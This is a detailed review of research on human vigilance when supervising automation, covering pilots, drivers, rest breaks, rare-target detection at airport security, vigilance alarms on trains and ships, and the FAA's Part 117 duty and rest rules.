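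Detection declined over time when participants had a simple task, as in Mackworth's research, and when they had a complex monitoring task alongside other tasks. Participants who had only the complex monitoring task caught the failure equally well early and late, which agrees with the 1993 finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do.

Tired attention could explain the decline, but so could growing complacency. By minute 25, a participant has seen the automation work perfectly the whole time and has more reason to ignore it than she had at minute 5. Each session also has only one failure, so it gives one hit or miss, which is too little to estimate sensitivity, criterion or lapses.

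Most of these participants had only minutes of training, but the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices. It also reports that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

### Airline pilots in a simulator

Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and Schooler, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They measured how often the pilots missed something they were supposed to report (*Vigilance impossible*, 2015). The two researchers had previously run an experiment on what pilots think about while automation flies the aircraft.

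In that earlier experiment, 18 pilots flew an arrival into New York's John F. Kennedy airport that required them to cross one point at 16,000 feet and a later one at 6,000 feet. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else about the flight (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated to the flight. The pilots chose how much automation to use. At the higher level, the flight computer worked out when to descend and how fast. At the lower level, the pilot planned each descent and entered the settings.

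Pilots thought about the task at hand 27 percent of the time with the higher level of automation, compared with 50 percent at the lower level. They thought more about the rest of the flight instead, 56 percent of the time compared with 29 percent. Unrelated thoughts hardly differed, at 18 percent with more automation and 21 percent with less. Unrelated thoughts depended much more on whether the pilot had anything to do. Pilots reported them 2 percent of the time when they were operating the automation and 25 percent of the time when they were not. Pilots also reported them 21 percent of the time when the aircraft was on course to meet its altitude and speed limits, but 7 percent when it was about to miss them.

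These results support the designers' usual claim that automation frees pilots to think ahead. But only 24 of the 144 answers came from pilots using the lower level, and pilots may have chosen that level when the flight was already going badly. The experiment does show that experienced pilots let their minds wander when a flight is going well, which is also when a supervisor is waiting for something to go wrong. It did not compare early thoughts with late ones or count missed faults, so it does not show that vigilance declined over time or that pilots failed to check the automation.

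In the 2015 experiment, 16 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours acted as pilot monitoring, the pilot who checks the flight path and the other pilot's actions. They had to make the routine callouts as the aircraft approached or left its assigned altitudes. Each pilot monitored two arrivals and one approach, which lasted 16.5 minutes on average. The other pilot worked for the experimenters and had instructions not to volunteer help.

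The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and only one pilot missed none. The miss rate did not differ significantly between the first, second and third callouts in a flight segment. The pilots therefore missed callouts at a constantly high rate, with no vigilance decrement that the experiment could detect.

The experiment could not have detected a small decline. Casner and Schooler argue that 16.5 minutes was long enough for a decline to appear, because much of the decline in laboratory experiments happens in the first 15 minutes. But they had only 47 or 48 callouts at each position. With a success rate of about 75 percent, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 15 percentage points between the first callout and the third. A decline of 10 points, about the size Mackworth found in his first half-hour, would probably have gone unnoticed.

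Interruptions explain some of the misses. Pilots made 82 percent of the callouts that came due while they were only monitoring, but 42 percent of those that came due while they were talking or operating equipment, missing 15 of 26. At the miss rate for pilots who were only monitoring, they would have missed about 5, so interruptions probably added about ten misses. An earlier example is Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in 1972, whose crew did not notice that their aircraft was descending into the Florida Everglades while they were trying to work out why a landing-gear light had not come on.

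The remaining misses happened when the pilots were not visibly busy. In answer to regular questions, they reported unrelated thoughts 36 percent of the time. Casner and Schooler compared each callout with the thought that the pilot reported next, up to two minutes later:

| Next reported thought | Callouts made on arrival | Callouts made on approach |
|---|---|---|
| About the flight | 53 of 58 (91%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
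| Unrelated to the flight | 15 of 22 (68%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

Mind wandering was associated with missed callouts on the arrival but with successful callouts on the approach. Casner and Schooler attribute this difference to breaks in the work. On an arrival, a published procedure lists all the altitudes, so the pilot has to prepare for the next callout as soon as one is over. On an approach, the pilot often has to wait for the controller to assign a new altitude, and can think about other things during the wait without missing a callout.

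The paper suggests that pilots deliberately saved their daydreams for these breaks, but the evidence for this is modest. On the approach, 84 percent of unrelated thoughts came during breaks, but so did 74 percent of all the questions (81 of 110, which the paper misreports as 84 percent). Pilots therefore daydreamed in the breaks only slightly more than they would have by chance. Across both phases, they reported unrelated thoughts 43 percent of the time in breaks and 31 percent of the time when a callout was pending and they should have been watching the altitude. This difference indicates that they had only a little control over when their minds wandered.

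Pilots were at least as likely to report unrelated thoughts at the start of a flight segment, before the aircraft had begun to descend, as later on. Casner and Schooler suggest that laboratory volunteers have to learn how rarely they are needed, whereas pilots already know and can start daydreaming immediately. If so, experienced monitors may show no decline during a watch but still miss things, because they start in the state that novices reach by the end. This fits the expectancy theory of the decrement, but the experiment did not compare pilots with novices.

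The monitoring role also seemed to matter. When the automation was doing most of the flying, the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring had much the same job, and they spent similar amounts of time talking or operating equipment. Yet the same pilots reported unrelated thoughts 21 percent of the time as pilot flying and 41 percent of the time as pilot monitoring. Monitoring pilots' thoughts wandered only slightly more often when the other pilot used the automation (37 percent of the time) than when the other pilot flew by hand (33 percent).

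The paper's subtitle attributes monitoring failures to "diligence, distraction, and daydreaming", but its data support only distraction and daydreaming as causes. Casner and Schooler attributed 9 of the 35 misses to interruptions, 8 to unrelated thoughts and 6 to both. They could not explain the other 12, and they attributed none of the 35 to the strain of a long watch. The idea that diligent monitoring fails comes from earlier laboratory research.

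An altitude callout also differs from Mackworth's double jump because the pilot knows the altitude in advance and has to remember to speak when the aircraft reaches it. A missed callout is therefore partly a failure of memory, and a pilot who said nothing may still have noticed the altitude. The 25 percent miss rate is evidence of unreliable checking, but it does not measure how often pilots would miss an unexpected fault.

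### Partially automated driving

A driver in a partially automated car has less training in supervising automation than a pilot, but may have to watch for longer with less to do. In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) reviewed 20 papers on cars that do some or all of the driving but rely on the driver to take over if necessary. They excluded studies in which drivers did other things, such as using a phone, so their evidence concerns people who were supposed to be watching the road and the automation.

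One of the clearest declines comes from a study on a real highway, in which 22 drivers pressed a button whenever they felt a small motor vibrate during an hour of driving. They responded more slowly with the automation on than when driving by hand, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. Three simulator experiments, with 22 to 25 drivers each, also found that responses to emergencies tended to slow over time during automated driving, and even a small delay in braking can cause a collision.

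Other measures showed no consistent decline. Drivers did not become significantly slower at reporting a particular billboard in one simulator or red cars in another. Responses also did not slow consistently when drivers had to react to only one of two signals, such as a high tone but not a low one. McWilliams and Ward suggest that frequent test signals may keep drivers engaged by giving them something to do. That is plausible, but the vibrating motor also gave drivers something to do, and their performance still declined.

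In the billboard experiment, whether drivers became slower over time depended on the task. The 25 drivers did not become significantly slower at reporting billboards, but they did become slower to respond to emergencies. Their alpha rhythm, a pattern of brain activity that increases when people pay less attention to their surroundings, also grew stronger. Without the emergency measurements, this change in brain activity would have seemed to have no effect on what drivers noticed.

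McWilliams and Ward also count slower responses with automation than without it as a vigilance decrement. That comparison alone doesn't show whether responses slow over time. In an experiment with 168 people, a parked van pulled out in front of the car, and drivers who had been using automation took longer to respond. A driver with her hands off the wheel may need longer to take over in the first minute as well as the thirtieth. The delay is a serious safety problem, but a break would shorten it only if it had grown during the drive.

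Unlike the pilots, drivers reported more mind wandering as time passed. In a simulated automated drive of about 40 minutes, 20 people reported more of it when questioned during the last five minutes than during the first five. Perhaps these drivers were still learning how little they had to do. Sleepiness may also explain the increase, since in one 50-minute simulator study drivers' eyes were closed for a growing share of the time. McWilliams and Ward tried to exclude studies of sleep-related fatigue, but a monotonous drive can make even well-rested people drowsy.

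### Waiting and watching

A supervisor may be inattentive because she has been working for an hour or because nothing has required her attention for the last minute. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these effects. Twelve volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle. The display showed altitude, speed, heading and flap position, all of which drifted slightly. Occasionally the autopilot made a larger change that lasted three seconds. The volunteers had to accept or reject each large change depending on whether it was in the same direction as the previous one, even if that one had affected a different reading.

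The gap between large changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. Short gaps were the most common, and the researchers chose the mix so that a change did not become more predictable the longer a volunteer waited. If it had, volunteers might have responded faster after long gaps. They responded more slowly after long gaps. This failure to stay engaged develops within a minute or two and can happen at any point in a watch, so it isn't a decline over the whole session.

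The volunteers did explore the display less as the session went on, and also after long waits, but other features of their eye movements and blinking differed between the two conditions. Software using such features could predict response times better than chance. That could eventually help a cockpit system distinguish a pilot who needs relief from one who needs something to do, though twelve volunteers are far too few to establish this. The performance analysis excluded the roughly 10 percent of trials with no response. In Mackworth's terms these were probably misses, so the experiment measures how quickly and accurately people judged the changes they responded to, rather than how many they caught.

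Rann and Almor studied how performance declines over time when people do two tasks at once. In two experiments, 123 participants responded to some targets and ignored others while doing a tracking task in a driving simulator. Performance declined within about 12 minutes on some measures, but the timing varied between measures and depended on how fast the targets came. The participants were not supervising automation, and those in the first experiment were undergraduates. The result still counts against the idea that a second task is enough to prevent the decrement.

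### Are laboratory watches too simple?

Critics have long objected that real monitoring work is unlike Mackworth's clock test. Casner and Schooler cite Mackie, who argued in 1987 that people outside the laboratory can seldom stare at a display for long. Studies of lifeguards and prison guards found that other duties frequently interrupted their scanning. Supervisors also understand the system they are watching and have reasons to care about it, whereas a laboratory volunteer may be taking part for course credit.

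According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, Parasuraman held the opposing view that people still have the same vigilance problems when an automated system malfunctions or something unusual happens. Researchers have since reported decrements in tasks such as detecting cyber intrusions, operating semi-automated trains and controlling industrial processes.

The objection is strongest for busy work. The pilots in the 2015 experiment rarely had more than a few minutes of uninterrupted monitoring, and their misses had more to do with what they were doing or thinking than with how long they had been watching. Mackworth's curve would have been a poor guide to when they would miss a callout. The 1996 experiment also partly supports the critics, because performance declined on a simple monitoring task but not on a complex one done on its own. But the decline returned when participants had other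 tasks as well, as most real supervisors do.

The objection that laboratory tasks are duller than real ones is less convincing, because real supervision can require far fewer interventions. In one on-road study that McWilliams and Ward describe, drivers needed to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about once every two to four hours at 65 miles an hour. Parasuraman's participants had to step in at least twelve times an hour. If rare faults are harder to stay ready for, laboratory results may overstate how well people supervise very reliable machines.

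Training and experience don't prevent misses, since pilots with thousands of hours missed a quarter of their callouts. It is still unclear whether they prevent a decline over time. The only direct evidence from professionals here covers periods of about 15 minutes during descent, one of the busier parts of a flight. None of these experiments tested pilots on a night-time ocean crossing, which has hours of level flight and little radio traffic and is much closer to Mackworth's conditions. His results are still a reasonable guide for a long, quiet watch like that. During a descent, an airline would probably prevent more misses by protecting the monitoring pilot from interruptions than by relieving her every half-hour.

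## How long should a spell of monitoring last, and what restores attention?

The obvious remedy for flagging attention during a long, quiet watch is a break. Norman Mackworth's observers recovered fully when they rested for half an hour after their first half-hour of watching.

Mackworth had another group watch for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. The call helped, but urging alone had no effect, so the interruption probably mattered more than the message. Telling observers how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement*.

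Feedback may work differently, by showing an observer who missed a double jump that signals are still coming and giving her a reason to report doubtful ones. It is hard to provide outside a laboratory, though. Mackworth could provide it because he knew when every double jump occurred, but an airline can't give feedback about a fuel leak that nobody noticed.

A half-hour rest after every half-hour of watching requires two people for each post. In 1958, Jenkins tested much shorter breaks. His participants watched a version of Mackworth's clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. In the group that worked without interruption, detection fell and responses to the light slowed. Another group stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes, about a tenth of the session, and both declines were much smaller. In the same year, McCormack found that an interruption after 40 minutes made responses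 faster again, and that a longer interruption helped more.

### Can a change of task replace rest?

If a pause helps by breaking the monotony, a brief change of task might work just as well, with little interruption to the watch. Ariga and Lleras tested this in 2011 with a repetitive 50-minute computer task. According to the University of Illinois' *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find*, they divided 84 people into four groups. One group did only the task. Two groups memorised four digits beforehand and had to respond if any of them appeared, but only one of these groups saw the digits, twice during the session. The last group saw the digits but was told to ignore them. Performance held steady in the group that responded to the digits and dropped in the other three.

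Ariga and Lleras attributed the usual decline to habituation, in which people respond less to something they meet repeatedly without consequence. They proposed that the goal of a task fades if a person holds it in mind for too long, much as people stop noticing the feel of their clothes. They suggested that briefly dropping the goal and then resuming it would restore it.

Ariga and Lleras's finding has not held up well. In *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, Helton and Russell (2012) gave 498 people a visual monitoring task. Some had brief task switches, some had cues unrelated to the task, and the comparison groups had neither. Sensitivity fell and responses slowed by similar amounts in every group. Ross, Russell and Helton (2014) tested both switches and rest in *Effects of breaks and goal switches on the vigilance decrement*. Switches again made no difference.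 The first rest reversed the loss of sensitivity, but a second one later in the session did not. Ariga and Lleras had only about 21 people in each group, so their result may have been luck. However, both failed replications involved the same researchers, who favour the resource-depletion theory, so another test by someone with no stake in the dispute would be useful.

Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, compared rest with other uses of the same time. Ovals flashed on a screen every 1.2 seconds, and students had to press a key if one appeared 25 millimetres from the centre but not if it appeared 20 millimetres away. The task was demanding enough for performance to decline within five minutes. In the larger of two experiments, 521 students watched for about three and a half minutes, were interrupted for 1 minute 46 seconds, and then watched again. The resting group saw a countdown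 to the end of the break, because Helton and Russell thought that waiting for an unannounced restart would itself require vigilance. Other groups did a memory task or looked for a rare letter, and one group carried on with the ovals.

| Activity during the interruption | Change in sensitivity (A′) | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest with a countdown | +0.053 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | 4 ms slower |
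| Watching for a rare letter | +0.004 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering positions | −0.011 | 18 ms slower |
| Carrying on | −0.043 | 41 ms slower |

Only the resting students clearly improved on both measures. In the smaller experiment, with 266 students, those who switched to looking for letters lost about as much sensitivity as those who never stopped.

Helton and Russell put a lot of weight on the order of the results. They reasoned that an activity relieves only the mental resources it doesn't use, so they predicted that rest would help most, followed by remembering letters, then the other two tasks in either order, and finally carrying on. Two of the 120 possible orders fit this prediction, so chance would produce a match less than 2 percent of the time. This calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because almost any theory would put rest first and carrying on last. The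 distinctive prediction was that remembering letters would help more than the other two tasks, and chance would produce that result one time in three.

Their measure of sensitivity, A′, is also a problem, because simulations by McCarley and colleagues showed that it can fall when observers only become stricter about when to respond. The rest may therefore have restored the students' willingness to respond as much as their ability to judge distances.

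A longer change of task may do some good. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, 2025), 45 students pressed a key for every digit except 3 for about half an hour. Halfway through, some watched a three-minute film of landscapes, some did a demanding colour-word test, and the others carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only among those who carried on, but the groups had just 13 to 17 people each, and the film's advantage over no break could have been chance. Neither interruption stopped the students' minds from wandering more as time passed. The scenery probably did not matter, since a meta-analysis described in *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* (2026) found no clear evidence from five vigilance experiments that images of nature restore attention better than control conditions.

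A supervisor who has been watching for half an hour should rest instead of moving to another screen, and she should know when the rest will end. How long the rest should be is much less clear. Pauses of 30 seconds, nearly two minutes and half an hour have all helped, but in different tasks and after watches of very different lengths. Detection tasks also measure recovery less reliably than faster tests because they yield few responses, as *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* points out.

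Breaks may reduce output less than the lost working time suggests. Wendsche, Lohmann-Haislah and Wegge (2016), in *The impact of supplementary short rest breaks on task performance*, pooled 11 studies of extra short breaks within a shift, with 705 participants. The breaks reduced working time by 9.3 percent on average, yet the quantity of work rose by 0.12 standard deviations and its quality by 0.23. These gains in general performance are small and may not carry over to detecting rare faults.

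### Limits on continuous watching

A limit on continuous watching helps most if it takes effect before detection has fallen very far. The hit rate of the observer in the earlier example drops from 85 to 70 percent in half an hour. If it drops steadily and then stays level, and every break restores it completely, she averages 72 percent in two-hour spells, 74 percent in one-hour spells, 78 percent in half-hour spells and 80 percent in 20-minute spells. Cutting a two-hour spell in half gains her only 2 percentage points. Most of the possible benefit requires spells of half an hour or less.

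*Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a 2022 review, calls for controllers to take a break after every two hours of continuous work, because performance in supervisory tasks declines over time. But that decline doesn't justify a two-hour limit in particular, since in Mackworth's data much of it had happened within the first half-hour. The review also cites two studies by Tucker and colleagues in which the benefit of a break lasted only for the first half-hour back at work, so a controller on a two-hour spell would spend the last 90 minutes without it. The review finds conflicting evidence on the best length of breaks and no consistent guidance on their timing.

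Two hours may still be a sensible limit. Controllers spend much of a busy shift talking to pilots and issuing instructions, which is very different from watching a clock. Each handover also has a drawback, because the incoming controller has to build up a picture of the traffic. At night, a long enough break allows a short sleep, which helps with sleep-related fatigue whether or not it reduces the vigilance decrement.

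Sharpe and Tyndall write in *Designing for human attention* that vigilance research determined the intervals between controllers' breaks, citing a 1977 chapter that classifies vigilance tasks. A classification can identify tasks in which attention is likely to decline, but it can't show that two hours is a better limit than one. The two-hour limit seems to be a practical compromise that vigilance research supports only in a general way.

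Sharpe and Tyndall cite an experiment on lifeguard surveillance in which performance fell within five minutes under complex conditions. Swimming pools rotate their lifeguards, but no pool could rotate them as often as this result suggests. Lifeguards who changed places every five minutes would spend much of the day walking, and nobody would be properly watching the water for a moment during each handover. Whoever sets the interval has to weigh these drawbacks against the decline in performance, so the choice will always be partly a matter of judgement.

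A lifeguard's next task may matter more than the exact interval between rotations. A guard who moves to another chair sees a different part of the pool but is still on watch, much like the students who switched from ovals to letters. If the students' results carry over to lifeguards, a rotation should include some time off watch.

Airports limit spells at the X-ray screen for the same reason, and screeners can do plenty of other work at a checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand. An airport can't use the ovals experiment to decide how many minutes to allow, because it tested students on a very simple display for a total of seven minutes. The airport would need to measure how well its own screeners detect weapons at different points in a spell. Real weapons turn up far too rarely for that, and their rarity also makes them harder to find.

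### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, this effect does not need time to build up, so it can make a screener miss a knife in the first bag after her break.

Signal detection theory predicts this effect for an observer who is fully alert. Suppose her sensitivity is 2.7, as in the earlier example, and she wants to make as few errors as possible, treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a proportion p of items contain a target, her best criterion is

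c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

When half of the items contain a target, the logarithm is zero and she should favor neither response. As targets become rarer, more items can cause false alarms, so she should require more evidence before reporting a target.

| Items with a target | Best c | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.81 | 30% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.70 | 64% | 0.1% |

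With a strict criterion, a screener checking 10,000 items that include 100 targets would miss 64 targets and raise about 11 false alarms. With a neutral criterion, she would miss only 9 but raise nearly 900 false alarms. The strict criterion is the wrong choice for an airport, since missing a bomb is far worse than opening a suitcase for nothing. But a screener sees false alarms lengthen the queue every day, and she may never come across a bomb in her career.

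*The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun tested the effect of target frequency. They showed observers a row of six discs every two seconds, and a target was a row in which one disc was slightly larger than the others. The proportion of targets ranged from 2 to 36 percent. When targets were more common, observers had more hits and more false alarms, as the theory predicts if they needed less evidence to report a target.

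Rarity also affects how long people look. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, note that people searching for rare targets are quicker to decide that nothing is there. A screener who clears a cluttered bag too quickly may never look at the corner with the knife in it, and then asking her to report anything doubtful won't help.

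The experiment by Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues indicates that rare targets can also worsen the decline over time. Participants watched dots move towards an object in the centre of the screen. The dots normally turned away before reaching it, and participants had to press a button when a dot of a particular colour failed to turn. Half of the dots of that colour were targets in some blocks, and only 6 percent were in others. Each block lasted 110 seconds, and participants spent about half an hour on each condition.

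In the first block, participants missed 29 percent of the frequent targets and 40 percent of the rare ones. The miss rate for frequent targets then fell to about 17 percent, while the rate for rare targets rose to 76 percent by the final block. Each block contained only two rare targets per person, so the single-block figures are rough, but the evidence for a difference was consistent from the fourth block onwards. Both conditions lasted equally long, so time on task can't explain the difference. Participants with frequent targets both expected more targets and had much more to do, and the experiment doesn't show which of these kept their performance up.

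### False images at airport security

Some airport X-ray machines increase the number of weapons screeners see by adding false ones. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag. The screener doesn't know which bags will contain one, and has to press a button when she sees a threat. If she presses it for a false threat, the machine displays a message that the threat was artificial and removes the picture so that she can check the real contents. If she clears the bag, it displays a message that she missed a false threat. The machine records the result either way.

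Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures doesn't apply here, since a picture of a gun in a suitcase doesn't make the X-ray machine seem faulty.

The results from discs and moving dots suggest that more frequent targets should help, but the table above implies that they would have to be quite frequent. If false images appeared in one of every 100 bags, an observer who only wanted to minimise errors would still miss 64 percent of them. At one in ten she would miss 30 percent, but she would very often stop the belt for weapons that weren't there.

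The messages may help more than the extra targets. Mackworth's feedback reduced the decrement. A message about a missed gun also gives the screener a reason to take misses more seriously, especially if a manager will see it too. In the formula, treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm has almost the same effect as making targets ten times as common. With that weighting, her miss rate at one false image per 100 bags would fall to 31 percent, and the queue would move faster than with an image in every tenth bag.

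All of this supports the principle, but it doesn't show that screeners find more real weapons. They might learn to recognise the pictures in the machine's library, or to notice flaws in how the software blends a picture into a bag, without getting better at spotting a bomb of a new design. A rising hit rate on false images is therefore weak evidence of better security. A stronger test would compare screeners who work with and without false images, using realistic test bags that none of them had seen.

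Managers can also use the records to measure individual screeners if there are enough images. A screener who catches 16 out of 20 has a hit rate of 80 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 percent. Her manager also needs to know how often she stops harmless bags.

An airport could also combine the records of many screeners to find out how long a spell at the screen should last. It would need about 120 false images from the start of spells and another 120 from the end to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 85 to 70 percent in the share that screeners spot. A large airport could collect these fairly quickly, but it would have to let some screeners work beyond the usual limit to learn how well they perform after it. Planted defects could in principle be used similarly to find out how long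 a spell of code review should last.

### Alarms that require a response

Trains and ships use simpler devices, which check only that somebody responds. A railway vigilance device runs a timer while the train is moving. When it runs out, a light or buzzer prompts the driver to press a button or pedal, which restarts the timer. On many trains, using the power or brake controls also restarts it. If the driver does nothing, the device applies the brakes.

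A ship can't always stop safely, and a large one takes a long time to stop, so a bridge alarm is used to alert other crew. The officer on watch has to reset it within a set period. Otherwise a light flashes on the bridge, and an alarm sounds there if nobody responds. If there is still no response, an alarm sounds in the cabin of the captain or another officer, and finally where more of the crew will hear it.

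These devices are good at detecting that the person on watch has fallen asleep or collapsed, but much less useful for detecting inattention. Chen and colleagues stopped their students at intervals to ask whether they had been concentrating, then looked at the key presses from just before each question. The students had responded in about 0.36 seconds whether or not their minds were on the task, but their accuracy was 89 percent when their minds were elsewhere, compared with 94 percent when they were concentrating. A driver can similarly answer a buzzer out of habit while thinking about something else, and the device will register the same press as it would from an attentive driver.

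Response speed might be a better indicator of attention when prompts are infrequent. Jenkins found that participants who were responding quickly to his occasional light flashes were also, on average, at their best in watching the clock. A device that timed each press could perhaps give early warning that a driver is drowsy, but an ordinary one detects only whether the driver presses.

The buzzer is also unlikely to restore attention to the track. In the 2012 experiment with 498 people, cues unrelated to the task did not slow the decline. A prompt would be a better test of attention if the driver had to look outside to answer it, for example by entering the colour of the last signal. But that would give the driver another task, and because the driver would not control when the prompt appeared, it might come at a bad moment. A driver who entered the right colour might also still not have noticed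 someone on the line.

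## How do the rules on pilots' duty and rest work?

Airline regulators limit how long pilots may be on duty, lower the limit at night, and require airlines to give pilots time to sleep beforehand. These rules are meant to prevent fatigue, whereas an alarm can wake a train driver who has dozed off but leaves him short of sleep. In the United States, the rules are in Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, gave its reasons for them in *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012).

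Part 117 sets limits over hours, days and months, and its scientific basis is mostly research on sleep. People often describe such rules as a defence against the vigilance decrement, but Mackworth's observers got worse within half an hour.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Many of the fatigue models used in aviation build on the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. *The two-process model of sleep regulation* (2016) still described it as a major framework for sleep research. The model combines sleep pressure (Process S), which builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep, with a daily rhythm set by the body clock (Process C). The rhythm makes people sleepiest in the hours before dawn, however long they have been awake.

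Sleep pressure runs from 0 to 1. If it is S₀ at the start of a period, then after t hours it is

awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀)e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: S = S₀e^(−t/4.2)

The time constants, 18.2 hours for the rise in sleep pressure during the day and 4.2 hours for its fall during sleep, come from the version that Daan, Beersma and Borbély published in 1984. A time constant is the time pressure takes to cover about 63 percent of the distance to its limit, so pressure falls more than four times as fast as it builds up.

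A simple wave can stand in for the body clock:

C = A cos[2π(h − p)/24]

Here h is the time of day, p is the time when the body clock promotes wakefulness most strongly, and A is the size of the rhythm. Bits of Sleep's *Two-process model equations and parameters* (1998), a University of Zurich page, gives the 1984 value of A as 0.12. If p is 4 p.m., the rhythm is lowest at 4 a.m., the middle of what the FAA calls the window of circadian low (2 to 6 a.m.). In the full model, the rhythm also shifts the levels of sleep pressure at which a person falls asleep and wakes up.

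A pilot who regularly sleeps eight hours a night wakes with a sleep pressure of about 0.09 and goes to bed at about 0.62. The equations give these values for a day duty and a night duty:

| Duty | Pressure at start | Pressure at end |
|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m. to 9 p.m., awake since 5 a.m. | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 11 p.m. to 9 a.m., awake since 7 a.m. | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 11 p.m. to 9 a.m., with a nap from 7 to 10 p.m. | 0.30 | 0.60 |

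Without a nap, the pilot begins the night duty with as much sleep pressure as she has at the end of the day duty, although the night duty is four hours shorter. A three-hour nap removes most of the difference, if she can sleep in the early evening. It doesn't shift her body clock, which will still reach its low at 4 a.m.

Scheduling software applies the same reasoning to a whole roster. The planner enters the proposed duties, and the program estimates when each pilot will sleep, predicts her alertness hour by hour, and flags the flights on which it is too low. The planner can then move a flight, lengthen a rest or add a pilot. The accuracy of the forecast depends on the sleep estimate, which doesn't account for disruptions such as a noisy hotel.

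Fatigue models also influenced the rule. At the request of the regional airlines' association, Washington State University tested some of the proposed duty limits with SAFTE, a widely used model, and with its own unvalidated model. Both indicated that the limits for duties starting between 4 a.m. and 6 p.m. were stricter than necessary. The FAA accepted the SAFTE results for morning starts and raised those limits.

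### How the Colgan Air crash led to the rule

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop operating as Continental Connection Flight 3407 stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain responded to the stall warning by pulling back on the controls, which made the stall worse. He had apparently spent the previous night in the crew lounge at Newark airport, and the first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle to start work.

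The crash made pilot fatigue a political issue, although the FAA points out that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, did not call fatigue a cause. The board did recommend action on fatigue. It had linked fatigue more firmly to an earlier accident, in 2004, when a Corporate Airlines flight hit trees short of the runway at Kirksville, Missouri, killing 13 people. It found that fatigue had probably affected the pilots' decisions, because they had had a short night, an early start and a long, demanding day of several flights.

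The NTSB had been making recommendations about fatigue since 1972. The old rules effectively let pilots work up to 16 hours a day, at any time of day. They nominally required nine hours of rest, but airlines regularly shortened it, and pilots spent part of it travelling to and from hotels.

In June 2009, four months after the Colgan crash, the FAA set up a committee of airlines, pilots and scientists to suggest new limits. Congress passed a law, signed in August 2010, that gave the agency a year to issue a final rule. The FAA received more than 8,000 comments on its proposal. It published the rule in January 2012, about five months late, and gave airlines two years to prepare.

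Part 117 might not have prevented the crash that led to it, because an airline can give a pilot a whole night off without ensuring that she spends the night in a bed. The FAA complained that some pilots commuted irresponsibly or did not use their rest periods to sleep, but its rule makes pilots responsible for how they commute and use their rest, and sets no limit on commuting.

### The daily limits

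Part 117 limits both a pilot's flight duty period and the flight time within it. The duty period runs from when the pilot has to report until the aircraft parks after the last flight, and its limit depends on when it starts and how many flights it includes. *Table B to Part 117*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), lists these limits for crews without extra pilots. The flight time limits are in the copy of Part 117 on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations.

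For a duty with two flights, the start time makes a large difference:

| | Report at 7 a.m. | Report at 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Longest flight duty period | 14 hours | 10 hours |
| Latest planned finish | 9 p.m. | 9 a.m. |
| Most flight time | 9 hours | 8 hours |
| Previous duty must end by | 9 p.m. the day before | 1 p.m. the same day |
| Hours on duty between 2 and 6 a.m. | 0 | up to 4 |

Suppose an airline plans two four-hour flights, with an hour of preparation and two hours on the ground between them. That makes 8 hours of flying and 11 hours of duty. If the crew starts at 7 a.m., the duty is three hours under the limit. If they start at 11 p.m., the flying is just within its limit, but the duty is an hour too long. The airline could shorten the stop, add a third pilot, or start at 10 p.m., when the duty limit is 11 hours.

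A two-flight duty that starts at 9, 10 or 11 p.m. or at midnight must end by 9 a.m. Aloha Air Cargo had asked the FAA to use finishing times explicitly, but the agency thought this would not suit every airline. Because the table's limits change in steps, a pilot with two flights may work for 13 hours if required to report at 6:59 a.m. but 14 hours if required to report a minute later. A pilots' union suggested a smooth formula instead, but the FAA rejected it as too complicated.

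Pilots who make more flights in a duty period usually have a shorter limit on its length. For a duty period starting at 7 a.m., the limit falls from 14 hours with one or two flights to 11.5 hours with seven or more. Southwest, UPS and the Air Transport Association, an airline trade group, objected that the evidence did not support reducing the limit for extra flights. The regional airlines' association, whose members' pilots make many short flights, thought extra flights probably add to fatigue. The FAA conceded that nobody had measured pilots' performance over several flights. It relied on studies in which pilots reported being more tired after more flights, and on the extra work of each takeoff and landing. Because nobody knew how much each flight added to fatigue, most of the reductions start only at the third or fifth flight.

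If something unexpected happens before takeoff, the captain and the airline can extend the duty period by up to two hours, but not the flight time. If the crew learns on the ground that the flight will exceed the flight-time limit, the aircraft has to return to the gate. The FAA insisted on this because some airlines had planned flights of 7 hours and 59 minutes under an 8-hour limit, knowing that the flights would probably take longer. Once in the air, the crew may exceed both limits as far as necessary to land safely.

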